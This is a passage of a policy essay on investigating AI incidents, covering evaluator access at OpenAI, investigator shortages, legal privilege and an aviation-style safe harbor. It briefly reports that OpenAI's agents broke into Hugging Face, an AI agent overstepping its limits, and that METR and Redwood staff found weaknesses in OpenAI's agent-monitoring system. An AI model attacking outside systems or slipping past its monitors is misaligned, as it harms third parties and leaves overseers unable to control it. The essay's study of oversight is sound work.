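Many AI safety researchers say the program falls far short of what OpenAI promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of groups but argues that their limited access does not meet Altman's pledge. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo itself complained in December that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo could not determine whether models act against users or whether safeguards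 would detect it. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Without such an explanation, readers might take an inconclusive report as reassurance.

Limited access can still be useful if evaluators have a specific question. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had spent three weeks on similar work at Anthropic in the spring, also successfully. A monitoring system protects against many models at once, so testing it is an efficient way to investigate an organizational safeguard. Repeating the test at several developers could also show which weaknesses are common across the industry.

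### Practical limits on wide inquiries

Even with full access, there would be too few investigators. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents, according to Walker. If each incident took as much work as METR's team of three did in six days at OpenAI, 10,000 incidents would take one person more than 700 years. Most will turn out to be trivial, and AI can do much of the sorting, as it did in Anthropic's search. But people still have to choose which incidents deserve a serious investigation.

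More money will help, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to investigate incidents. Training enough people who understand both machine learning and accident investigation will take longer. The current arrangements also rely heavily on METR, which is working at both OpenAI and Anthropic. This makes it easier to compare the companies, but if METR misjudges something, there may be nobody else able to notice.

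Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A description of a training method could help a rival, and details of a weakness in a safeguard could help an attacker. Every outside group that receives such information is another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably cite the episode as a reason to share less.

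A public investigator could read everything, including the company's secrets, and publish only part of it. The public would still have to trust the investigator's judgement, but the company would not decide what to remove.

Legal privilege is harder to get around. In the United States, a company can usually keep its confidential communications with its lawyers out of court, along with much of the work those lawyers commission to prepare for a lawsuit. A developer that expects to be sued may therefore ask its lawyers to direct the incident inquiry. A court could still order the company to produce an agent's transcripts, because privilege does not protect the underlying facts, but the company may be able to withhold its own analysis of why a manager ignored an alert.

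Legal privilege is a bigger obstacle to investigating organizations than single systems, because an outsider with the model and the transcripts can work out much of what an agent did but has no comparable way to reconstruct a private meeting. The protection is also uncertain enough to discourage people from writing things down. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. Sharing a privileged analysis with outside evaluators can also weaken the protection, so a company's lawyers may advise against it.

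In September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging an unfair business practice. Employees who know that their words could appear in such a case may be less frank about their own or their colleagues' mistakes. Organizational inquiries would suffer most, because they depend on people being willing to describe a company's habits.

### Safe harbors

A safe harbor legally protects a company from certain penalties if it meets stated conditions, such as reporting an incident early and honestly. GovAI proposes piloting one for AI developers.

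The events of 2026 show why one might help. Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. Within a week of its October report, the FTC had sent it a long demand and the government had publicly criticized it. The FTC's investigation had begun earlier, so the disclosures did not cause it. Even so, a competitor's lawyer could easily conclude that the safest policy is not to search.

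American aviation has used a limited safe harbor since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it within 10 days to a program run by NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules. The Federal Aviation Administration can still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it will normally waive the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and pilots lose it if the agency has found another violation in the previous five years.

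These exclusions would be useful for AI. Protection for near misses would encourage reports while there is still time to prevent harm, without excusing a developer whose agents had already attacked someone. Removing the protection after a repeat violation would keep some pressure on companies that report the same problem again without fixing it.

Opponents can point out that an AI developer, unlike an individual pilot with a licence to lose, has a legal department. It could file a vague early report to secure protection before anyone understood how serious the event was. Lower penalties could also make developers less careful. If the safe harbor blocked private lawsuits as well, the victims of an attack would bear their own losses for the sake of a policy meant to help the developer learn.

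Protecting reports could also hinder wider investigations. If regulators promised never to use protected reports against a company, they might be unable to act when those reports revealed a pattern. A developer that had disclosed ten related near misses could then be harder to investigate than one that had disclosed none.

A safe harbor also cannot get a company to report incidents it has not noticed. OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so a promise of leniency could not have led OpenAI to report it earlier. Requirements to monitor agents and keep records would have been more useful in that case.

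A pilot could avoid the worst of these problems by waiving fines for prompt reports of near misses while still letting victims sue and regulators count the reports as evidence of recurrence. Companies would lose the protection if they hid important facts or failed to make the repairs they promised. Some would still stay silent, since they may fear a wider inquiry more than a fine. The regulator running the pilot could gauge how many by tracking how often outsiders discovered an incident before the developer reported it.
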